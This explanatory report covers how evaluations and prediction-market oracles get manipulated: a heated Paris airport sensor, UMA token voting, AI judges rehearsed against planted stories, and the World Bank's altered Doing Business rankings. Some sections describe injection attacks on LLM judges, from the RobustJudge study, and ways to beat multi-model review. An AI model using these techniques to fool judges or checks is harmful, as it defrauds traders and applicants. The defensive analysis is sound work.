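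All three providers produced their data for other purposes. Météo-France's readings help pilots and air traffic controllers choose runways and calculate take-offs, and Hallali says weather stations are designed "to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference". When an organisation starts making expensive decisions with someone else's data, it increases the reward for tampering, while the provider's security stays the same. Tampering may also harm the provider's existing users, in this case airline passengers.

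### Why an AI judge would have accepted the reading

If an AI evaluator had settled the contract for 15 April, it would have been prompted to find the highest temperature recorded at the airport. The station's data would have contained 21.9°C, so the right answer under those terms, rounded to a whole degree, would have been 22. Even an impartial evaluator would have paid the wrong people.

A more capable model would have received the same number. Prior knowledge sometimes leads models to reject a false reference answer, but it would not have helped here because a maximum of 22°C is unremarkable for Paris in April.

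An evaluator given the minute-by-minute readings, the humidity and the figures from nearby stations might spot the anomaly as Hallali did. It would then need instructions on what to do about it. If the contract pays on the recorded temperature, the evaluator must still answer 22, even if it suspects the reading is wrong. If the contract pays on the real temperature, the evaluator has to decide how much suspicion is enough to overrule an official reading, and traders can no longer predict the result from the station's data.

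Andrew Hall's proposal to lock a judge's model and prompt on a blockchain would not have helped either. Bankless argues that such a judge must also give exactly the same output when rerun on the same input, so that losing traders can check the result. That would expose an operator who had secretly changed the model, but every rerun on the Paris data would produce the same wrong winner. Hall's proposal also lets traders inspect the judge's sources before they bet. Honest traders need this information, but it would also help an attacker work out which sensor to heat.

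### Taking the median

A simple remedy is to use several sources and take the median, which is the middle value when the readings are in order. Suppose two other stations both read 17°C while someone heats the airport's sensor to 21.9°C. The median of 21.9, 17 and 17 is 17°C, so the false reading has no effect. The mean would rise to 18.6°C.

| Readings (°C) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
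| 21.9, 17, 17 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| 21.9, 21.9, 17 | 20.3 | 21.9 |

With 2*f* + 1 sources, the median stays within the range of the honest readings even if an attacker controls *f* sources. In sorted order, the median is number *f* + 1 from either end. If it were higher than every honest reading, the median and the *f* readings above it would all be false, which would require *f* + 1 corrupted sources. The same argument shows that it can't be lower than every honest reading. Three sources therefore withstand one corrupted source, and five withstand two. An attacker who controls *f* + 1 sources can set the median to any value.

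This result guarantees only that the median lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. Honest stations a few kilometres apart often disagree. If two of them read 17.4 and 18.2°C, an attacker who controls the third can put the median anywhere between those figures, which can change the outcome of a bet on whether the temperature passed 18°C. A contract with such narrow margins needs more stations or a wider gap between outcomes.

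The order in which the market takes the maximum and the median also matters. Suppose someone heats one of three stations at six o'clock, then drives to a second and heats it at eight. If the market takes each station's maximum for the day and then the median of those maxima, two of the three maxima are false and the attacker wins. If it takes the median of the three stations' readings each minute and then the highest median of the day, the attack fails, because only one station is wrong at any moment. To beat the second method, the attacker has to heat two stations at once, which takes an accomplice.

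Averaging over time gives some protection even with a single sensor. MGR Online's *กลุ่มทุนลึกลับป่วน Polymarket ปั่นราคาบิทคอยน์ ฟันกำไร 8.2 ล้านดอลลาร์ ก่อนดีลระดมทุน 2 หมื่นล้าน* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Polymarket switched its short-term cryptocurrency bets from the price at a single instant to an average over a period. Traders had been pushing the price of bitcoin on a large exchange in the last seconds before a contract closed, and 821 suspect accounts had made $8.2 million in two months.

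A five-degree spike that lasts twelve minutes raises an hourly average by one degree. On 15 April that would have raised the evening's figure from 16.9 to 17.9°C, probably not enough to exceed the afternoon's. The attacker could respond by heating the sensor for an hour, but somebody would be more likely to walk past in that time.

### Sources that only look separate

The guarantee depends on *f*, the number of sources that an attacker can corrupt, and counting websites is a poor way to estimate it. The airport's readings go to Météo-France, and other services and public databases then copy them. An AI evaluator that searched the web on the evening of 15 April might have found 21.9°C on three sites and 17°C on two, which gives a median of 21.9°C. All three sites would have been repeating one sensor, so a single heater would have corrupted three "sources".

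Common ownership has a similar effect. If one company runs three stations, an employee who can edit its database can change all three readings from a desk. Having three stations still protects against a stranger with a hair dryer, who has to visit each one.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that each of three stations has a 5% chance of being corrupt on a given day, independently of the others. At least two are corrupt with probability

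3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The median therefore cuts the risk from 5% to less than 1%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that someone alters the database all three stations share. The total risk is then at least 2%, however many stations the company adds.

Even separately owned stations are not independent in this sense when one person has a reason to attack several of them. Someone who expects to win $21,000 can buy a second hair dryer and recruit a friend to heat another station's sensor. The median helps most when corrupting each source takes a different skill or accomplice, for example because one station is behind an airport fence and another is on a university roof.

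The river fund from the earlier example could apply this to its pollution readings. Buying three probes from the same monitoring company would protect it from a technician who moves one of them, but not from a manager at the company who wants a particular applicant to win. Readings from the company, a university and the water authority would be safer if each has its own probe and sends its figures directly to the fund. The fund should first find out who owns each probe, who can edit its readings and whether any of the three organisations copies its figures from another. The probes should also be close together, because honest readings from different stretches of river can differ more than a forged one would.

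The front line in Ukraine is harder to measure this way. A contract could require two of three maps to agree on who holds a town, but the mapmakers may rely on the same videos and official statements, or on one another. Requiring the map to show the same result for several days would at least give others time to spot a bad edit.

### Why Le Bourget is no cure

After moving from Charles de Gaulle to Le Bourget, Polymarket still relied on one station. With one source, *f* in the formula 2*f* + 1 is zero, so the market still cannot withstand a single corrupted reading. Aakash Gupta, an analyst whom Clubic cites, also objects that Polymarket replaced one exposed data point with another. A better fence at Le Bourget would make an attack harder, but the contract would still pay out on whatever the sensor recorded.

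Using both airports would be a limited improvement. If one station reads 22°C and the other 17°C, the mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe. Adding a third station would show which of the two is wrong.

A market could also keep its choice of station secret until betting closes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a gambling syndicate in Albany, New York, once ran a lottery on the temperatures of randomly chosen cities. If a market drew one station out of ten at the end of the day, somebody who had heated a single sensor would have only a 10% chance of affecting the result. As with random audits, the deterrent depends on the odds, and a one-in-ten chance of winning $21,398 is still worth far more than a $119 stake. A random draw therefore works better in combination with a median.

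Any of these designs can also include a pause for investigation. If the market had withheld payment whenever the airport's reading differed from those of neighbouring stations by more than, say, three degrees, both April spikes would have triggered a pause. Infoclimat's members raised the alarm within hours of the first spike. After a pause, however, someone has to decide which reading counts, and on Polymarket such disputes can go to a vote among token holders.

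## An oracle decided by vote: UMA and Polymarket

Polymarket sends its hardest disputes to UMA, a blockchain service whose token holders vote on the answer. The tokens trade like any other cryptocurrency and each carries a vote, so anyone with enough money can buy influence over the answer.

Polymarket's own staff decided disputes until early 2022, when the company reached a settlement with a US regulator over alleged rule violations. According to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, handing disputes to a scattered group of outsiders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond US rules.

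### From a proposed answer to a vote

Once the result of an event seems known, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to challenge it by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. According to Polymarket's documentation, a first challenge only opens a new round with a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote.

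Before the vote, anyone can post evidence on Discord, a chat platform, for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then vote for about two days. UMA uses a "commit-reveal" vote, in which each voter submits a sealed answer and opens it later, so nobody can copy the others. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them, and UMA fines those who vote with the minority. A proposer who wins gets their bond back plus half of the challenger's bond.

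The bond does little to deter a dishonest proposer. Suppose a trader would win $750,000 from a false answer and would lose a $750 bond if someone successfully challenged it. Proposing the false answer is profitable on average unless the chance of a successful challenge is above 99.9%. The main protection comes from traders on the other side of the market, who watch the proposals because a false answer would lose them money.

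Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. But by May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 bets that year, more than in all of 2025. Some disputes involve very large sums. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one about whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace deal.

### The minerals deal

In March 2025, Polymarket traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two sides had not reached an agreement. Someone had proposed "yes" as the outcome too early and someone else had challenged the proposal, but the UMA vote, which involved no AI judge, upheld it.

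CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one large token holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes. ForkLog gives the same figures and adds that the holder profited. Both outlets rely on Wu Blockchain, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A quarter of the votes would not have been enough to win alone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, indicates that an answer passes with about 65% of the votes. If the same threshold applied in March, "yes" still needed 53% of everyone else's votes (40 of the remaining 75 percentage points), compared with 65% without the holder. The holder made a false verdict easier, but many others must also have voted for it.

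They may have done so to avoid a fine. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so a voter does best by predicting how the others will vote. The truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on, but *SoK* warns that honest voters may abandon it if a large holder publicly backs another answer. Sealed votes make it harder for a large holder to sway others this way, though the holder can still announce a position during the debate.

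Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon and "against the expectations of our users", as quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*. Polymarket denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds, but promised clearer rules. In 2026 a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

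### What has changed since

In May 2025 UMA's voting app began showing voters Polymarket's clarifications, which are notes the company adds when a contract's rules prove unclear. This helps honest voters who might misread the rules, but it does not stop a holder who wants the wrong answer to win. Polymarket has also stopped using UMA's process for bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will go up or down, and settles them automatically.

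*UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), by the security firm OpenZeppelin, describes a larger change. It reviews software that connects UMA to Polymarket's new contracts and lets UMA restrict proposals to an approved list of people and set a different bond for each question. Only an approved account can record the final result, though a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market separately. Polymarket still says in its documentation that anyone can propose an answer, so the list may not apply to every market.

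An approved list of proposers should reduce careless proposals. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges it studied were to answers proposed before the specified time. But the new controls give more power to UMA's and Polymarket's administrators, and the auditors assumed that those administrators would act honestly. The outcome of disputes that reach the final vote still depends on who holds the most tokens.

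### What it costs to buy a verdict

A voting oracle is safe only while buying enough votes costs more than the verdict is worth. Let *W* be the value of all the tokens that vote, *α* the share needed to win, and *G* what an attacker would gain from a false verdict. The attacker needs tokens worth *α* × *W*. If cheating meant losing all of them, it would not pay as long as

*α* × *W* ≥ *G*

Liu and colleagues use this condition. With a threshold of 65%, $10 million of voting tokens can protect a verdict worth up to $6.5 million to an attacker.

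UMA's penalty does not meet this condition, because it falls on voters in the minority. An attacker who wins the vote pays nothing, and the honest voters pay the fine. Polymarket told Barron's (2026) that penalties create "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome", but that is true only for voters who expect to lose.

A successful attacker does risk a fall in the token's price once people notice the fraud. If the price falls by a fraction *d*, the attacker's tokens lose *d* × *α* × *W*, so the condition becomes

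*d* × *α* × *W* ≥ *G*

In 2025 all UMA tokens were worth $95 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. At the time, token holders were deciding a market with $242 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. Trading volume overstates the possible gain from an attack, because traders can sell the same shares many times. Liu and colleagues suggest using open interest, the total value of unsettled bets.

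The table applies the formula to the $95 million. The turnout figures and the 30% price fall are invented.

| Share of tokens that vote | Value of voting tokens | Tokens needed to win (65%) | Attacker's loss if the price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $95 million | $61.8 million | $18.5 million |
| 50% | $47.5 million | $30.9 million | $9.3 million |
| 20% | $19 million | $12.4 million | $3.7 million |

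With a turnout of 20%, any false verdict worth more than $3.7 million would be profitable.

These figures apply if the attacker recruits people who would have voted anyway, or buys their tokens. An attacker who buys idle tokens has to outvote all the honest voters, which would take another $35.3 million of tokens against $19 million of honest votes. Recruiting existing voters is therefore cheaper, and an attacker might not need many of them. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%. The number of people could be smaller still, since one person can own several wallets.

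A successful attack can lower the token price, which reduces *W* and makes the next attack cheaper. An attacker can also use the same tokens in several disputes at once. Even if cheating meant losing the whole $12.4 million in the last row, that would deter an attack on one verdict worth $3 million, but not on five such verdicts in the same round, worth $15 million together.

### Voters who have placed bets

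A voter who has bet on the false answer may not need a bribe to vote for it. Suppose a voter holds $1 million in tokens and would win $400,000 if the false answer passed. A 30% fall in the token price would cost this voter $300,000, leaving a profit of $100,000. If such voters hold $4 million of the $12.4 million in tokens needed, the attacker has to find only $8.4 million elsewhere.

Many UMA voters bet on Polymarket. The Journal linked at least 60% of voters active over a year to Polymarket accounts, and found that in nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome. Barron's randomly sampled 50 votes over four months and found voters with open bets in 36 of them. The investigations covered different periods and may have matched wallets to accounts differently, so the true share is uncertain.

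In all 36 cases, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. This is suspicious but does not prove corruption, because someone who believes the answer is "yes" will both bet on "yes" and vote for it. A better test would compare these voters with others in the same disputes who had no bets. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the potential conflicts were too small to matter. Anyone could check his claim by comparing each voter's bet with what the voter would lose if the token's price fell.

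One voter, who goes by "Scout", defended the practice to the Journal, saying that voters without bets spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those with money at stake do the research. He has a point about effort, but a bet also gives a voter a reason to ignore what the research finds. Scout belonged to a committee that votes on behalf of other token holders until it dismissed him over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

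Banning voters from betting would be hard to enforce because most of them are anonymous. Liu and colleagues propose keeping voters' tokens locked for a time after the verdict. Anyone could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of anyone who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the losers. The attacker would then lose everything, so *d* would equal 1. In simulations based on past disputes, rewards of up to about $120 per market attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that the system accepted. However, attackers could target the reviewer instead, and the design assumes that every question has a clear correct answer.

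The river fund could also require a bond from the inspector who decides whether past projects met their targets. As with penalties for forged papers, the bond multiplied by the chance of a successful challenge must at least equal the bribe, according to a reply to Agostinelli's forum post *Bounding Collusion in Capital Allocation DAOs via Subjective Human Oracles*. If an applicant offers 10,000 euros and challenges succeed against a quarter of false reports, the bond must be at least 40,000 euros. Agostinelli objects that bonds this large would exclude honest local inspectors.

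### A judge fixed in advance

In January 2026, a16z crypto published Andrew Hall's plan to replace the voters with an AI judge whose model and prompt are locked on a blockchain. Whoever creates a market would choose the model, the prompt and the sources the model may read. After the event, the model's answer would decide who gets paid.

Using a model instead of voters removes the incentives behind the minerals dispute, because a model has no tokens or bets and cannot be fined. It would probably have rejected "yes" on 25 March, because no official source had announced a deal. If traders can verify that the promised model ran, nobody could change the model or the prompt after seeing which answer would pay.

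Hall accepts that models misread articles, invent facts and apply rules inconsistently, but argues that a judge only "has to be predictable", because traders can allow for known flaws in their bets. This is a weak defence of a prediction market. Hall himself complains that unreliable settlement makes prices reflect how traders expect the judge to rule as well as how likely the event is, and a fixed judge with well-known flaws would have the same effect.

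He also warns that trading would fragment if every market used a different judge, and recommends trying the idea on small contracts first. People would still have to decide what to do when a model gave an obviously wrong answer. If they can overrule it, traders again depend on those people's honesty, but if they can't, the wrong traders get paid. The company that runs the model might also withdraw it before a long contract ends.

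The publisher, a16z crypto, has a financial interest in the subject because it is part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets. Hall works with a16z crypto's research lab and advises blockchain projects. The essay carries a notice that its views are not the firm's. It offers arguments but no test results, so its claims about accuracy need independent evidence.

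### Practising on the judge

False sources, such as an altered map or a heated sensor, can still mislead a fixed judge. Hall thinks planting a story in a major news outlet is expensive but may be feasible in a smaller one, and recommends using many different sources.

He does not discuss rehearsal. Once a market has published its model and prompt, an attacker can run the same model privately on draft after draft of a false story and plant only a version that works. Suppose each draft has an independent 1% chance of changing the verdict. The chance that at least one of 300 drafts works is

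1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Kota reports that an AI system built by UMA answers a question for about half a cent. At that price, 300 rehearsals of an attack would cost $1.50. The attacker would still have to get the story published and guess what else the model will read, so success is not certain. Hall counts on such attacks being "costly and uncertain", but rehearsal removes much of the uncertainty. The authors who rewrote papers to please an AI reviewer gained from similar access.

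A market could make rehearsal harder by publishing a list of ten models and choosing the judge from it at random after the event. The attacker would then need a story that fools most of them. Keeping the prompt secret would also help, but traders could no longer inspect it, and its author could sell it.

Rehearsal also helps honest traders, who can find out in advance how the judge handles an unclear rule. The market's creator can rehearse before anyone else sees the contract, and then choose a model that favours a bet they plan to make.

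### Sending disagreements to people

Kota tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on settled Kalshi questions. Each model received the same packet of up to ten web sources and had to answer yes or no. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, only about one percentage point below the result from combining all three models' answers and giving confident answers more weight.

When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong in 77% of cases. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The combined answers were right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies.

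In a second version, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy was only about 76%. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the counts do not support that explanation. The debating group got roughly 80 more questions wrong than a simple majority vote had, yet the models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the models saw one another's reasoning.

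Disagreement was more useful as a warning:

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota proposes letting the models settle only the first group, about 47% of the questions, and sending the other 626 to people. The models would then give about 12 wrong verdicts that no person checks. They might make more errors on new questions, because Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions he tested it on. He also did not measure how accurately people would settle the rest.

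He also did not test the system against planted sources. He suggests that a false story might fool two models but not the third, which would trigger a human review. A story that fooled all three would produce a confident, unanimous and wrong verdict, and an attacker who knew which models were used could test stories on them until one worked.

An attacker could also make the models disagree by fooling one of them, which is easier than fooling all three and is enough to send the case to people. If those people are UMA's token holders, the attacker can then try to buy the vote. A safer fallback would be a panel drawn at random after the models disagree. Its members would have no bets on the question and would have to give reasons for their decision.

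## Changed evaluation weights: the World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company. It used a formula, not AI, but the case matters for AI evaluators because an outside law firm documented how staff first considered changing the method, then changed the formula's inputs to get the ranks they wanted.

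Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, a review by six economists that the Bank commissioned, explain the formula. Each country had a raw result on 41 measures, such as the number of days it takes to register a company. The formula turned each result *y* into a score from 0 to 100:

100 × (worst − *y*) / (worst − best)

If the slowest country needed 101 days and the fastest needed one, a country that needed 21 days scored 80. The formula then averaged the scores within each of ten topics and averaged the ten topic scores, so each topic had a weight of 0.1. Many countries in the middle of the table had similar totals, so a small change could move one of them several places.

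### China in the 2018 report

The law firm, WilmerHale, interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), begins in 2017, when the Bank was asking member governments for more capital and expected China to play a key role. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms, and the investigators do not criticise them for complaining.

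On 16 October 2017 the team sent the 2018 report to the printer with China in 85th place, down from 78th. The next day aides to Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, told the team's managers to work out China's score with Hong Kong's data included. That would have put China 70th. One aide also asked about adding Macao, but the team had no data for it.

Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over on 18 October and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong. The report had begun to cover two cities instead of one in 11 countries with more than 100 million people (World Bank 2014), and it normally took a weighted average of the two. A manager proposed counting only the better city in each country. A senior director rejected this the next day because it would also have raised the ranks of China's peers.

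The managers could not find a method that helped only China, so they turned to the data. According to Machen and colleagues, they worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva, to find entries that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to other data. They changed three, in the topics on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. One change gave China a higher score for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so no other country's score had to change. The three changes raised China's total by nearly one point out of 100, which lifted it seven places, back to 78th.

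### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 report

The draft 2020 report listed Jordan as the most improved country, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. A team member went to Jordan to check its data and found them correct. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for legal rights and reducing the estimated time companies needed to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its figure too, though this did not affect its rank.

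Djankov also suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the local experts who supplied the country's data. The team confirmed most of Azerbaijan's reforms, but on his orders it left out reforms in three topics. Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points, and the country dropped off the list of top improvers. Djankov then learned that a planned change in how the report scored protection for minority shareholders would lower Azerbaijan's score further. The team normally consulted governments about such changes and introduced them in a later report. He introduced this one within weeks, which also lowered the scores of many other countries.

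Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that, after the correction, China fell to 85th, Saudi Arabia lost first place among the improvers, and Azerbaijan returned to the top ten.

### What the accused replied

Kim told the investigators that his staff may have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, though he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no evidence that he had directly ordered illegitimate changes.

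Georgieva, who had since moved to the International Monetary Fund, said "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" in a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business Scandal*. She denied asking Djankov to get involved. The senior director recalled her thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the negotiations.

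Djankov denied having any part in revising the 2018 report. The investigators did not believe him, because they had an email in which he approved the changes to China's data, and the Bank's access records showed he was in Washington when he said he had mostly been in London. He attributed the Saudi change to two senior officials responsible for the Middle East and North Africa, who both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. He maintained that leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms was correct and that the new scoring was more accurate, but admitted that he may have been wrong to introduce it without notice.

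He may have been right about the scoring. In the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), management says that the change was technically sound and that the team applied it to all countries alike. It was still improper to bring the change forward after learning whom it would hurt.

The team members who had manipulated the data reported it themselves. After anonymous comments in a staff survey in April 2020, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure. Eight members reported irregularities in June 2020. Auditors later interviewed 15 team members. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those, the same eight who had reported the irregularities, said they had done so. Many had feared retaliation, and the team did not approach management until Djankov had left the Bank.

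The World Bank paused publication of Doing Business in August 2020 and published its corrections that December (World Bank, 2020). It discontinued the report in September 2021, when its board released the investigators' findings.

### The dispute over Chile

An earlier controversy concerned only the ranking's method. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, said publicly that frequent changes to the method had moved countries up and down the ranking for reasons unrelated to their reforms, and had misled the public. His main example was Chile. According to the Center for Global Development's *Data Manipulation Scandal Could Topple Heads of World Bank and IMF*, his concerns about Chile were well founded and also applied to India. Romer resigned twelve days after first making the accusation.

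Alfaro and colleagues insist that this dispute is separate from the later manipulation. A new method can make a ranking move in misleading ways even if everyone who worked on it was honest. A reader who sees a country fall ten places can't tell whether its regulations got worse or the Bank started measuring something else. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer says that he had no part in the events of the 2018 and 2020 reports, but that they prove him right about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

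### Data, weights and method

A changed rank looks the same from outside whether someone altered the data (*e* in the earlier notation), the weights (*w*) or the method (*f*, the rules that turn evidence into marks).

| Act | In Doing Business | How an auditor can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the data | Three of China's entries in the 2018 report | Restoring the old entries restores the old rank |
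| Changing the weights | Proposed but dropped: counting only the better of two cities | The raw data are the same, but many totals move |
| Changing the method after seeing the results | The new scoring for minority shareholders | The decision is dated after the draft ranking |

The investigators report no change to the weights of the ten topics. The two-city proposal came closest to such a change, since it would have given the better city a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.

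A change of weights or method applies to every country, whereas a change of data can be limited to a single entry for a single country. Changing the weights or method therefore tends to have side effects, which stopped the two-city plan. This makes it harder to manipulate the ranking through a general rule that looks honest, but someone who has already seen the results can try several rules and propose the one with the most convenient side effects.

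To find out which change moved a country's rank, an auditor needs the old and new versions of the data, the weights and the rules. The auditor then recalculates the ranking three times, each time restoring the old version of only one of them. These calculations can't show anyone's motive, so the auditor also needs to know when each change was made and who had already seen the ranking by then.

### Finding the tipping point

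Suppose an evaluator marks two applicants on three criteria. A scores 8, 5 and 6, and B scores 6, 8 and 6. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A's total is 6.4 and B's is 6.8, so B wins.

Now hold the third weight at 0.2 and let the first be *w*₁, which leaves 0.8 − *w*₁ for the second. A leads by 2 points on the first criterion, trails by 3 on the second and ties on the third, so A's total minus B's is

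2*w*₁ − 3(0.8 − *w*₁) = 5*w*₁ − 2.4

This is zero when *w*₁ = 0.48, and A wins when *w*₁ is higher. Someone who wants A to win therefore has to move slightly more than 0.08 of the weight from the second criterion to the first, and doesn't need to change any mark.

An auditor can do the same for any two applicants and any two criteria. Let *M* be the winner's margin, and let *d* be the loser's mark minus the winner's on each criterion. Moving weight from criterion *j* to criterion *i* produces a tie once the amount reaches

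*M* / (*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)

This holds if *d*ᵢ is larger than *d*ⱼ and criterion *j* has at least that much weight. In the example, *M* is 0.4 and the *d* values are 2, −3 and 0. The shift needed from the second criterion to the first is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08. From the second to the third it is 0.13, and from the third to the first it is 0.2, which is all of the third criterion's weight. The smallest of these, 0.08, measures how fragile B's win is.

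In the river fund's contest, the village association beat the angling club by 6.9 to 6.6, and the same calculation gives a tipping point of only 0.043. Moving that much weight from "benefit to the river" to "local support" produces a tie. Few boards could explain why benefit to the river should have a weight of 0.5 and not 0.45, yet moving that 0.05 to local support would give the angling club the grant.

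With 200 applications, the fund only needs to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it.

### When the weights are sentences

A model that judges applications often has no numerical weights to recalculate. Its prompt may contain an instruction such as "consider above all the benefit to the river", and nobody can calculate how strong "above all" must be to change the winner. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change how much a criterion counts by rephrasing the instruction, even while the evaluator is running. The prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok was edited while it was running in 2025.

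Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the judging prompt matters when an applicant is trying to cheat, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their testing system, RobustJudge, gives a judge a good answer and a bad one, with text hidden in the bad one to make the judge favour it. They split judging prompts into six parts: the judge's role, the instruction to score or compare, the criteria, and any requirement to write its own answer first, explain the verdict or use a set format.

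They then ran the same attacks on four small models with different prompt templates, using translation tasks. In one attack, the bad answer pretends that the judge has already finished its work. These are the rates at which it succeeded:

| Judge model | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.25% | 49.17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.67% | 0% | 73.33% |

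The Arena-Hard template, the most detailed of the three, was the worst choice for Mistral and the best for Llama. An organisation therefore has to test a template with the model it will use, and can't pick one because it worked well with another model.

Li and colleagues also built a more robust template by changing one part at a time and keeping what helped. It cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B to 14.17%. They say it consistently outperformed existing templates, but it did worse than the Arena-Hard template they had started from on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search. Their three attacks on that model succeeded 6.11% of the time on average with the new template, compared with 2.08% with Arena-Hard.

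These experiments measured resistance to attack, not how far the ranking of honest applicants moves when someone rewrites a criterion. The template comparison also used small models that are now old. The experiments by Ding and others with reworded rubrics are closer to the Doing Business problem.

An auditor can still estimate a prompt's tipping point by running a fixed set of old cases under several plausible wordings of the criteria and counting how often the winner changes. As in the name-swap test, the auditor also needs a baseline, obtained by running the original wording several times.

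A simpler solution is to let the model mark each criterion separately and have ordinary software combine the marks using published weights. The prompt can still influence each mark, but the weights are numbers again, so anyone with the marks can check the total.

### Fixing the weights before the evidence arrives

An organisation should publish its weights before it receives any applications, and state in writing that it will apply later changes only to the next round. The Bank had a similar custom for its method. Employees told the investigators that the late change to minority-shareholder scoring broke this custom, but none of them could produce a written rule.

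An owner who publishes the weights early can still change the data later. Kim's office received the full ranking on 11 October 2017, five days before the team approved the report, when the ranking could still be changed. The investigators advised the Bank to consider keeping rankings within the team until the report was final. If the river fund's board sees no marks until the weights and data are locked, its members can't tell which change would help their favourite.

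A log of changes would have been especially useful at the Bank. In the three reports from 2018 to 2020, staff made 112 changes to the data after circulating the draft internally. The auditors found no documented approval from senior management for any of them. Nine also lacked an adequate written reason. Staff later reported the same nine as irregular, so a search for changes without an adequate reason would have found every change they reported.

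A future manipulator might log a plausible reason for a change, so someone independent also needs to read the log. Five of the nine changes had passed the team's three-stage review, but the reviewers worked for the managers applying the pressure. Eleven people could also unlock submitted data for editing, and the system kept no record when they did. The World Bank planned to notify managers automatically whenever someone unlocked a country's data, but in 2017 the pressure came from above those managers. The notice should go to someone whom the head of the organisation can't dismiss. That is harder to arrange when a government owns the evaluator, as in Albania.

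Before adopting new weights, an organisation can rerun old cases under them. If the river fund reran last year's 200 applications, it could publish how many of the 20 winners would have lost and what the new winners have in common. Similarly, the Bank could have published one year's ranking under both methods to show how much of a country's movement, such as Chile's, came from the new method. However, Alfaro and colleagues note that recalculating earlier years is sometimes impossible because nobody collected the data that the new method needs.

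An organisation can also report which ranks are fragile, for example by saying that B beats A unless more than 0.08 of the weight moves. Where a very small shift would reverse the order, it can declare a tie, take a second look or draw lots. Alfaro and colleagues went further and advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking and publish only the separate indicators, partly because the weights were arbitrary. A panel had recommended the same in 2013, but the Bank's management refused, arguing that the ranking attracted attention and opened discussions about policy. A grant fund can't follow this advice because it has to decide who gets the money.

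### Should the weights stay secret?

The argument for keeping the weights secret is that people aim at whatever earns points. Alfaro and colleagues report that some countries tried to raise their ranks with minor technical changes that took little effort. An applicant who knows that local support is worth a fifth of the marks may collect signatures from people with no connection to the river.

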